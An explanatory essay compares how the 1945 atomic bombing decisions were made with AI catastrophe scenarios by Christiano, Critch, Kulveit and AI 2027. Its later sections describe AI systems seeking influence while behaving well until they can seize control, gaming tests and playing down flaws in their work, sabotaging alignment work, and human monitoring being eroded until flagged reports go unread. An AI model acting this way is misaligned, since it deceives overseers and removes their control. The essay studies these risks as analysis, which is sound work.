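| Should Japan get a demonstration or a warning about the bomb? | The Interim Committee | Received its advice |
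| Should Kyoto be a target? | Stimson | Agreed |
| Should the ultimatum mention the emperor? | Truman and Byrnes, after Stimson's delay | Decided |
| Should a second bomb follow the first? | Groves, Stimson and the army staff, in the 25 July order | Probably discussed the order |
| When and where should the second bomb fall? | Officers on Tinian and the crew | None |
| Should a third bomb follow? | Truman | Decided |

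### What did Truman choose, and what did he know?

Groves later claimed that Truman had merely chosen not to upset existing plans. According to Troy Media's *Maj. Gen. Leslie Groves had a reputation for getting things done*, he also compared the President to "a little boy on a toboggan". The comparison fits the spring of 1945 quite well, but not Truman's later decision to halt the atomic bombing. Groves is also a biased witness, because a smaller role for Truman makes his own look larger. Wellerstein notes that Groves later tried to take credit for the halt, although at the time he was working to get the third bomb ready as fast as possible.

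The Stanford historian Barton Bernstein explains more fully why Truman didn't interfere. In a 1995 article, reposted by the blog Omnilogy as *The Atomic Bombings Reconsidered* (2020), he argues that Truman inherited the assumption that the country would use the bomb, along with many of Roosevelt's aides, who shared it. The project had cost about $2 billion and bypassed Congress, and a president who left the bomb unused would have had to explain the expense. On this view, Truman made a choice in that he could have questioned the assumption and never did, but he wasn't torn between two options.

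Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that Japan was already beaten and that American leaders used the bomb deliberately, because Truman wanted to impress Stalin before they settled the future of Europe and Asia. There is good evidence that American leaders were thinking about the Soviet Union. Byrnes, who became secretary of state in July, told the physicist Leo Szilard that the bomb might make the Soviets easier to deal with. Truman was visibly more confident at Potsdam after he heard about the successful test, and Churchill called him "a changed man".

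But even one person could have mixed motives. The historian Andrew Rotter recounts that Byrnes also told Szilard that Congress would be dismayed if the government spent $2 billion on a weapon and didn't use it. Alperovitz is more careful than some of his readers, and in a 1995 letter to The New York Review of Books he called it an "unanswerable question" whether the Soviet Union was in fact the reason. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *Historical Inquiry and the Public Memory*, most historians side with Bernstein, who regards the effect on the Soviets as a bonus rather than the main purpose.

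*The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) shifts the argument from Truman's motives to what he knew. Its main evidence is Truman's private journal for 25 July, the day after the last conversation about Kyoto. Truman wrote that he had told Stimson to aim at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors", not women and children, and that the target would be "a purely military one". Most scholars have treated this as self-deception or as something he wrote for posterity. Wellerstein thinks Truman meant it, because he had heard Stimson contrast Kyoto with Hiroshima and believed he was choosing a military base over a city.

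Some evidence suggests that Truman did not fully understand what was planned. A sample announcement that officials gave him named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Most Awful Responsibility*. A telegram that Stimson showed him on 24 July gave 6 August for the first bomb "of tested type" and 24 August for the second. It left out the untested uranium bomb, which would also be ready in early August, so Truman could easily have expected weeks between attacks. Wellerstein argues in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, a summary of the book, that Truman learned only on 8 August that Hiroshima was a city full of civilians, when the attack on Nagasaki was already under way.

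However, Truman had heard enough to suspect the truth. Stimson's April memorandum described a bomb that could destroy a whole city. On 6 June, Stimson told him he was afraid the air force would burn so much of Japan that the new weapon "would not have a fair background to show its strength". According to Stimson's diary, Truman laughed and said he understood. A weapon meant only for a naval base wouldn't have needed an undamaged city. The journal is therefore good evidence of what Truman told himself, but not of whether he had misunderstood his advisers or preferred not to understand them.

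The historian Peter Kuznick holds Truman more responsible. He compares Truman to the physicist Arthur Compton, who concluded in 1942 that if an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans, nobody must ever build the bomb. Truman also knew he faced an extraordinary danger, so he had reason to ask more questions than he did.

If Wellerstein is right, Truman approved an attack on a military base, and his subordinates carried out an attack on a city. If Wellerstein is wrong, Truman knowingly accepted a city as the target. Either way, there is no sign that Truman ever compared using the bomb with not using it.

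### Three ways to explain what a government does

Graham Allison's models of government are useful for cases like this. His *Essence of Decision* (1971) explains the 1962 Cuban missile crisis three times, using a different model each time.

The *rational actor* model treats a government as one person who has goals, compares the options and picks the best. Stimson's article uses this model, and so does Alperovitz, the article's best-known critic. They disagree only about the goal. Stimson says it was to end the war with as few American deaths as possible, and Alperovitz says it was to impress Stalin. The model makes it easy to assign praise or blame, which is probably one reason the argument has lasted so long.

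The rational actor model fits the record badly. A government bent on saving American lives would presumably have considered the bomb and the emperor's future together, but Stimson postponed that discussion because of who was in the room. Alperovitz's version fits the early years poorly. According to Groves, Roosevelt asked about using the bomb against Germany in December 1944, when the Soviet Union was still an ally against Germany. The model fits Truman's halt to the atomic bombing much better, because he had a clear option in front of him and gave a reason for his choice.

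In the *organisational process* model, what looks like a choice is the output of large organisations following their routines. Allison used it to explain why Soviet crews in Cuba built their missile sites in the same pattern as at home, which helped American analysts to recognise them. In 1945, engineers who measured success by blast damage designed a bomb for cities, and officers who wanted to see that damage clearly looked for cities that were still intact. Nagasaki is the best example, because under Handy's order the second attack would go ahead unless somebody intervened. If the order had covered only one bomb, someone in Washington would have had to choose to destroy a second city three days after the first.

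Allison's third model, *governmental politics*, explains an action as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs, interests and amounts of influence. The result may be one that none of them wanted. Kyoto survived because Stimson outranked Groves and overruled him. Grew wanted the promise about the emperor, but it failed because he lacked the support and information to press his case. Groves got his way on aiming points partly by keeping quiet about them.

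The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that the last two models assign leaders too little responsibility. A president appoints the officials who bargain and can overrule them, so he is responsible for what they produce. This is less true of Truman than of most presidents, because he had been in office for less than four months and had inherited nearly everyone who mattered except Byrnes. But Krasner's point still holds, because Truman was free to ask what was in Hiroshima.

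### Could he have stopped it, and would someone else have?

Truman could almost certainly have prevented the atomic bombings with an order in July. When he stopped the bombing on 10 August, the army obeyed immediately, even though Handy's order was still in force and Groves had nearly finished another bomb. Stopping it in July would have hurt him politically, especially if the war had dragged on and families had learned that he had left a weapon unused. But he had no rival who would have dropped the bomb if he refused.

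Truman's power to stop the bombing of Nagasaki was more limited in practice. He would have had to know that a second bomb was ready and that nobody planned to consult him, and if Wellerstein is right, he knew neither.

It is harder to say whether another president would have stopped the bombing. Wellerstein suspects that Roosevelt would also have used the bomb on Japan. But Roosevelt had followed the project from the start and often went against Bush's advice, so he might have chosen different targets, left more time between the attacks or offered Japan better terms. Wallace was vice-president until January 1945 and would have become president if the Democrats hadn't replaced him with Truman on the ticket. He had been on the small committee that advised Roosevelt about the bomb from 1941, so he would have needed no briefing. Yet Stimson never heard him argue against using it.

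Most plausible presidents would probably have used the bomb, though some would have used it differently. Truman's decision could therefore have made an enormous difference, but having him as president rather than someone else probably made much less difference to whether Hiroshima was bombed. Replacing Stimson at the War Department might have mattered more to particular cities. Groves said in the 1960s that Kyoto, which had about a million people, would have been the first city bombed. Without Stimson, it probably would have been, and Nagasaki might have been spared.

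The halt was Truman's most personal decision of the war, but it had no effect on the war because the third bomb could not have been ready before 17 August and Japan accepted the Allied terms on the 14th. Truman might not have kept to it. Japan's first offer to surrender arrived on the day of the halt, so he had a diplomatic reason to pause as well as a moral one. According to National Geographic (2020), he told a British diplomat on 14 August, hours before he heard of the final surrender, that he had "no alternative" but to order another atomic attack.

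Truman probably mattered most after the war, which a historian who looks only for the moment when he chose to drop the bomb would miss. Ross's (2026) review, *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, describes how Truman kept the bomb under his own authority after the war and resisted the generals who wanted custody of it. He handed over a small number of weapons during the Korean War but kept the sole right to order their use. Wellerstein gives him much of the credit for nobody having used one in war since Nagasaki.

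### What the comparison can't show

The Manhattan Project was a single state programme with one chain of command, and no other country had a bomb, so Truman could end atomic attacks altogether. The chief executive of a leading AI company can stop only that company, and a president who stopped every American company would still have to deal with China. Truman's power to halt the bombing therefore doesn't show that a committee like the one in *AI 2027* could prevent a disaster by voting to slow down.

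The war also made secrecy easier. Truman's officials kept the project from nearly all of Congress, and no newspaper could ask whether Hiroshima was a military base. Today's AI companies sell products to the public and employ people who sign open letters, although they can keep an internal system secret, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4. The bomb also did what its makers expected. Stimson and Truman disagreed with their critics about whether to use it, while the Oversight Committee has to decide whether a system is dangerous at all.

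Scientists began work on the bomb for fear that Germany would get one first, but by the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, the planners had already chosen Japan as the target. This is a reason to doubt that an AI company racing against a competitor would stop if the competitor fell behind, although the US government still had another enemy to fight and a company might have no other competitor.

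A writer turning the summer of 1945 into a scenario would probably put the branch point at Potsdam, with Truman making the decision. The 29 May meeting, where Stimson couldn't mention the bomb in front of Grew, would make a dull scene, and nobody there thought they were deciding whether to destroy a city.

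## What do AI failure stories without decisive individuals explain?

Several AI researchers have written stories in which humanity loses control through ordinary choices that nobody sees as decisive. Similarly, the officials who put off the question of Japan's emperor in May 1945 did not think they were deciding whether to destroy a city. In these agentless stories, people buy software, run companies and pass laws, but no single choice settles the ending, and a writer could replace any of the people without changing it.

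### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that aren't. Police can count reported crimes more easily than crimes they prevented. A campaign can more easily tell whether it persuaded a voter than whether it helped him work out what he wants. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps the ones that score well, so it will improve results on easily measured goals much faster than on the others.

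In the story, companies, police forces and legislators hand more of their work to systems that score well, and for a while nearly everyone benefits. Eventually the systems raise profits mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and reduce crime complaints by suppressing them. Investors who try to use their wealth to influence the world get advisers who make them believe they are succeeding. People notice some of these problems and fix them with better measures and special rules. But the arrangement becomes too complicated for people to reason about, so the repairs also need systems trained by trial and error, which have the same flaw.

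Christiano expects the public to push for reform without knowing exactly what to reform. Educated people will disagree about whether anything is wrong, because many of them really are getting richer. A country that slows down sharply will fall behind its rivals. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

In the other half of the story, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Training can't easily remove them, because doing a task well is a good way to gain influence, so a system that wants power scores as well as one that wants to help. These systems behave well as long as that gains them influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail, the failures spread, and the influence-seekers now have more to gain from exploiting the disorder than from behaving well. People could also lose control quietly,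 when a military leader gives an order and nothing obeys it.

Something like the first half of Christiano's story already happens on a small scale. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems that routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the answers to known tests directly into a program or playing down problems in their work. Researchers can still catch much of this behaviour, but Christiano's story depends on a time when they can't.

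Readers doubted that the slow decline could last. Rohin Shah thought people would probably avoid it by default, because they could also use AI to improve their own reasoning. Carl Shulman argued that intermediate states are unstable, because people who still have fairly trustworthy AI will use it to build better AI and undo the damage, while people who have lost that ability will soon lose almost everything. Christiano agreed that the decline might look brief to an onlooker, with a robot takeover perhaps a year or so later.

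He also accepted that his wording had understated the violence. A Vox article on the story gave the impression that people would merely become irrelevant, but the systems he had in mind would control the armies. A story with no decisive scene can easily be misread this way.

Another reader compared the sudden breakdown to every world leader launching a coup at once, which is possible but unlikely unless they can coordinate. Someone replied that many Chinese military commanders became warlords at about the same time in the early twentieth century, without especially strong coordination. The AI scenario similarly requires many separate systems to each decide that it is time to act.

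### A web of companies that nobody runs

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, went further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He wanted to show how humanity could die out in a multipolar future, where several groups have powerful AI, without any person, company or machine being the cause.

In his main story, the "production web", technology companies sell software that advises managers. The software works so well that it begins to manage staff directly and replaces managers, including some chief executives. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly all companies automate. The automated companies then trade mostly with one another, in mining, construction, electricity and precision manufacturing, until they no longer need anything from outside. They stop using human-run banks because the banks are too slow, and regulators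 lose the payment records they relied on.

Consumers are delighted at first because goods are plentiful and cheap, which also makes it hard to prove in court that the companies harm anyone. By the time everybody agrees that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals, their factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

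Critch then retells the story with different people, but the ending stays the same. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate instead of losing their customers, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or fall behind.

He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and she catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Stopping one walker from going may even be harder than persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says that roles and market structure predict the outcome better than particular companies do. He would look at whether monopolies and unions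 exist, where regulation fits in, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators.

A war can also kill everyone without any individual deciding the outcome. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks, and each promises to answer an attack with total destruction. Then one system falsely detects an attack. If retaliation is automatic, everyone dies. If human officers have to approve it, they receive the same false information, follow their publicly announced instructions, and everyone still dies. The officers make the final decision, but both countries' threats had already determined how they would respond to a false alarm.

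Critch thinks the production web has two compatible explanations. One is that many participants destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part. The other is that competitive pressure drove people out of every position of control. Someone who prefers the first would try to give every company and AI system strong objections to harming people, while someone who prefers the second would try to reduce the pressure. He recommends both approaches, but says researchers should look for causes outside the 'default "cast" of agents' that people use to tell stories about the future.

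### Why wouldn't the assistants warn anybody?

Christiano was among the first to object to the production web. He accepted that competition would make companies produce and invest a great deal, but couldn't see why their owners would end up with nothing. He argued that if the AI system running a company really served its board, it would tell the directors where things were heading. If people were running out of oxygen, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as it had to build factories.

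Critch answered that the board would already have told the system to stop checking in. Meetings slow the company down, so the directors gradually give them up, though the system warns them each time that it will understand their wishes less well. Each board wants the others to stop cutting meetings, but they don't reach an agreement, partly because competition law makes that difficult.

Christiano thinks a system that keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what they want is simply misaligned. He sees the production web as a familiar failure happening in many companies at once, and he thinks the remedy is to build assistants that do what people want.

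Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to care about people. Christiano imagined an economy whose average owner reinvests 99 percent of income, and one owner who reinvests only 95 percent and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger, that owner's share of it has fallen by about half. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share reinvested, the loss is nearer a third. Either way, competition this mild would take an extremely long time to eliminate anyone. Critch thought companies that care only about growth could have a much larger early advantage, because they can act faster and reach agreements with one another more easily.

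Shulman doubted that governments would stand by. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced about 40 percent of the world's output, and they had invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would tell leaders that the leaders themselves were going to die. A few governments could then force a slowdown, much as a few have avoided nuclear war. Another participant replied that the leaders might trust advisers that were honest but bad at judging military risks.

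Critch put the chance of extinction this century through such a race at 10 percent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI power at no more than about 3 percent. He said both figures had fallen over the previous three years.

The record of 2026 supports part of each position. Executives and researchers warned of the race without any AI adviser telling them to, but Anthropic still dropped its promise to pause because its rivals might not pause. The boards in Critch's reply face the same problem. However, many people still doubt the danger that the executives and researchers warned about. Shulman was imagining a clear forecast of death from an adviser with an excellent record, and no government has had such a forecast.

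### When institutions stop needing people

Neither story explains why governments, courts and markets usually serve people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that they do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't work without human labour, taxes and cooperation. The second reason is easy to miss because nobody has lived under institutions that could work without people.

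Their account begins with the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century. People can buy goods mainly because they earn wages. If AI does their work more cheaply, wages may rise at first, because AI makes the remaining human work more productive, then collapse before the last jobs disappear. Young people and employers may stop investing in skills they expect machines to have, which would speed up the change.

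Next, governments come to depend less on their citizens. A state that taxes wages needs educated workers, and one that conscripts soldiers needs a population willing to fight. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which can often ignore its citizens and buy the loyalty of its elites. Even dictators need police officers who will obey, and automated police would remove that limit on their power.

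A belief that destroyed everyone who held it used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. If AI systems produced and chose most of what people read, they would also change culture faster than societies could learn which ideas were harmful.

The three changes reinforce one another. Suppose voters respond to lost wages by demanding a generous basic income. The payments keep people fed, but the state now supports its citizens instead of being supported by them, which gives it leverage over them. If voters ask the state to protect them from harmful AI content, they give it more control over what they think. Each remedy makes people rely more on another institution that is weakening for the same reasons.

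This could happen even if no AI system lied or plotted and every system did what its owner asked. People's incomes might keep rising while their share of decisions shrank, or they might become unable to afford land, energy and food. Kulveit and colleagues think that, in the worst case, this could end in human extinction.

### Would people just let it happen?

Jedlička objects that the feedback in these accounts nearly always makes things worse. In them, bad changes in the economy spread to politics and culture, but few people organise to reverse them. He thinks this reduces the public to onlookers. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He suggests that modern office workers may be better placed to organise than either group.

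He also expects Europe, China and the United States to introduce AI at different speeds under different rules, so one smooth worldwide decline seems unlikely. Fear of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, by strengthening movements that restrict it. He calls this a "social singularity" and notes that it could make the original prediction self-defeating.

But the machine-breakers mostly lost, and he grants that their direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues would add that earlier protesters could strike because employers needed them, and could frighten governments that relied on human soldiers. They argue that AI removes this leverage. The dispute therefore depends largely on when people organise. They can win protections while their work still matters, but may have nothing to withhold once machines have replaced them.

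In *It's 2030 and we fucked up*, Boaz Barak argues that a permanent underclass could not last under democratic government, because economic pain for most voters would force politicians to respond. Kulveit and colleagues could accept this for the first ten years but doubt it afterwards, because politicians would probably respond with the state payments that worry them. Barak recognises the problem of a state that no longer depends on human officials, but he treats it as a separate danger, in which somebody seizes power.

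Critics often complain that stories without decisive individuals name nobody who could act. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI dangers by type, partly supports this complaint. It classes gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event, and concludes that much of the work of managing it would come late, by controlling how society uses AI and making sure that people can meet their needs. By then, the people doing this work may have lost much of their influence.

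The complaint is only half right, since Critch's story includes managers, banks, regulators, judges and voters, and gives more kinds of people something to do than most of the OpenBrain story does. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of output and of major business decisions, limiting its influence, and strengthening human control. But these stories lack a deadline. A legislator who reads *AI 2027* learns that October may be too late, whereas one who reads about gradual disempowerment could reasonably put off acting until after the next election. Kulveit and colleagues also concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

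### The same events, told the other way

The crisis in *AI 2027* can be told without a memo, a leak or a decisive committee vote. In this invented version, OpenBrain's staff start out reading every report of suspicious behaviour by its AI systems, about 200 a week in April. The number doubles each month as the company runs more copies, reaching 12,800 a week by October. Nobody decides to stop checking, but the team asks Agent-3 to sort the reports, then lets it close the routine ones, then raises the threshold for what counts as unusual because researchers complain about delays. By October people read fewer than 2 percent of the reports. Agent-4 sabotages its alignment work, and the evidence is in a closed report.

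In this version, the spring and summer matter. A reader can see that in May the company needed more reviewers, or a limit on how many copies it ran per reviewer. Competition with DeepCent appears through a series of reasonable requests to save time rather than in a single frightened speech.

Barak suggests an even smoother version, in which a single system changes continuously, rather than a series of numbered agents building one another. Its misalignment would either grow or shrink over time, since he finds it hard to believe that it would stay constant. There would then be no particular Agent-4 to vote on, and the thing to watch would be which way the system's misalignment is moving.

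The rewritten story also hides a deliberate choice. In the original, ten people have evidence of sabotage and could go back to a safer system, but six of them vote to carry on. If real executives were ever in that position, blaming growing workloads would excuse them too easily.

Critch's production web scenario can just as easily include a decisive official. Suppose Elena Marsh runs a national banking regulator, and a bank asks her to let it settle payments without human approval. Her staff can't explain how the bank's biggest customers make their money. The finance minister reminds her that a neighbouring country approved a similar bank last month and its exports are booming. The story could end with her approving the request, or with her refusing and publishing her staff's report, after which other regulators copy her and the automated companies have to keep records that people can follow.

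This version has a licence, a date and somebody with the legal power to refuse, all of which Critch's version leaves vague, so a campaigner would know which office to write to. But it makes Marsh look far more powerful than she is. Suppose twenty countries could host the bank, the companies need only one, and each regulator is independently 90 percent likely to refuse. The chance that all twenty refuse is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 percent. Making Marsh certain to refuse raises it only to about 13.5 percent. If a treaty cut the number of possible hosts to three, each still 90 percent likely to refuse, the chance that all of them refuse would be about 73 percent. The decisive scene in the story would then be the negotiation of the treaty.

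### Evidence that could tell them apart

The two kinds of story predict different things, and some of them are visible years before a catastrophe.

| | Story with a decisive choice | Agentless story |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs | Alarming evidence reaches a few managers, who disagree about it | People check less and delegate more, with no single incident to explain it |
| Effect of a new leader | The company's safety choices change | The company soon behaves as before |
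| Effect of one company holding back | It may change what happens to everyone | Rivals overtake it or it gives way |
| Evidence against it | Companies with very different leaders all make the same choice | One country or company refuses and the others follow |
| Most useful measures | Getting evidence to people who can stop a project | Changing the rules for everyone, so that caution costs less |

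The events of 2026 fit neither kind of story neatly. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their riskier work in the summer and resumed it within weeks. Their managers made choices, as in stories centred on decision-makers. But the two companies had different leaders and chose pauses of similar length, which suggests that competition may limit how long a pause can last. This is weak evidence, because there were only two companies and the incidents weren't identical.

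Testing gradual disempowerment would take longer. If AI spreads through most office work for ten years and workers still receive about 60 percent of national income, Kulveit and colleagues' account will look much weaker. If workers' share drops by ten points while output grows and elections go on as normal, the account will look stronger, even if nobody can identify the decision that caused the drop.

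The stories also lead to different research priorities. Christiano thought the easiest way to reduce the danger was to make each AI system do what its user wants. Critch thought companies would pay for that work anyway, so an additional researcher should study how companies and countries could reach agreements. Both wanted some of each kind of research.

Which story is more realistic depends on how fast AI improves. Christiano wrote that with fast enough progress he would expect something closer to the familiar picture of a sudden takeover, because the same problems would occur inside one AI laboratory before the systems had spread across the world. *AI 2027* may therefore describe much the same failure as the second half of his story, but within a few months and inside one company. The fast version has individual decision-makers because a company has managers. If progress takes twenty years,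 the systems will be in banks, armies and hospitals before anything goes wrong, and no committee will have authority over all of them.

Speed alone doesn't make individuals decisive, though. In Critch's fastest version, automated organisations that trade in a digital currency spread through the economy within a year, and by the start of the second year they are covering the planet with factories. Many of them compete from the start, so no chief executive can stop them. The number of leading developers also matters, because a committee at the only company with dangerous systems could prevent a disaster, at least while its lead lasted.

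With five well-equipped American developers, one committee can do much less. Suppose each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of causing an irreversible accident. The chance that at least one does is about 41 percent. If one company's committee votes to stop and eliminates its own risk, the chance falls to about 34 percent. That would be well worth doing, but most of the danger would remain with the other four companies, whose managers had no part in the vote.
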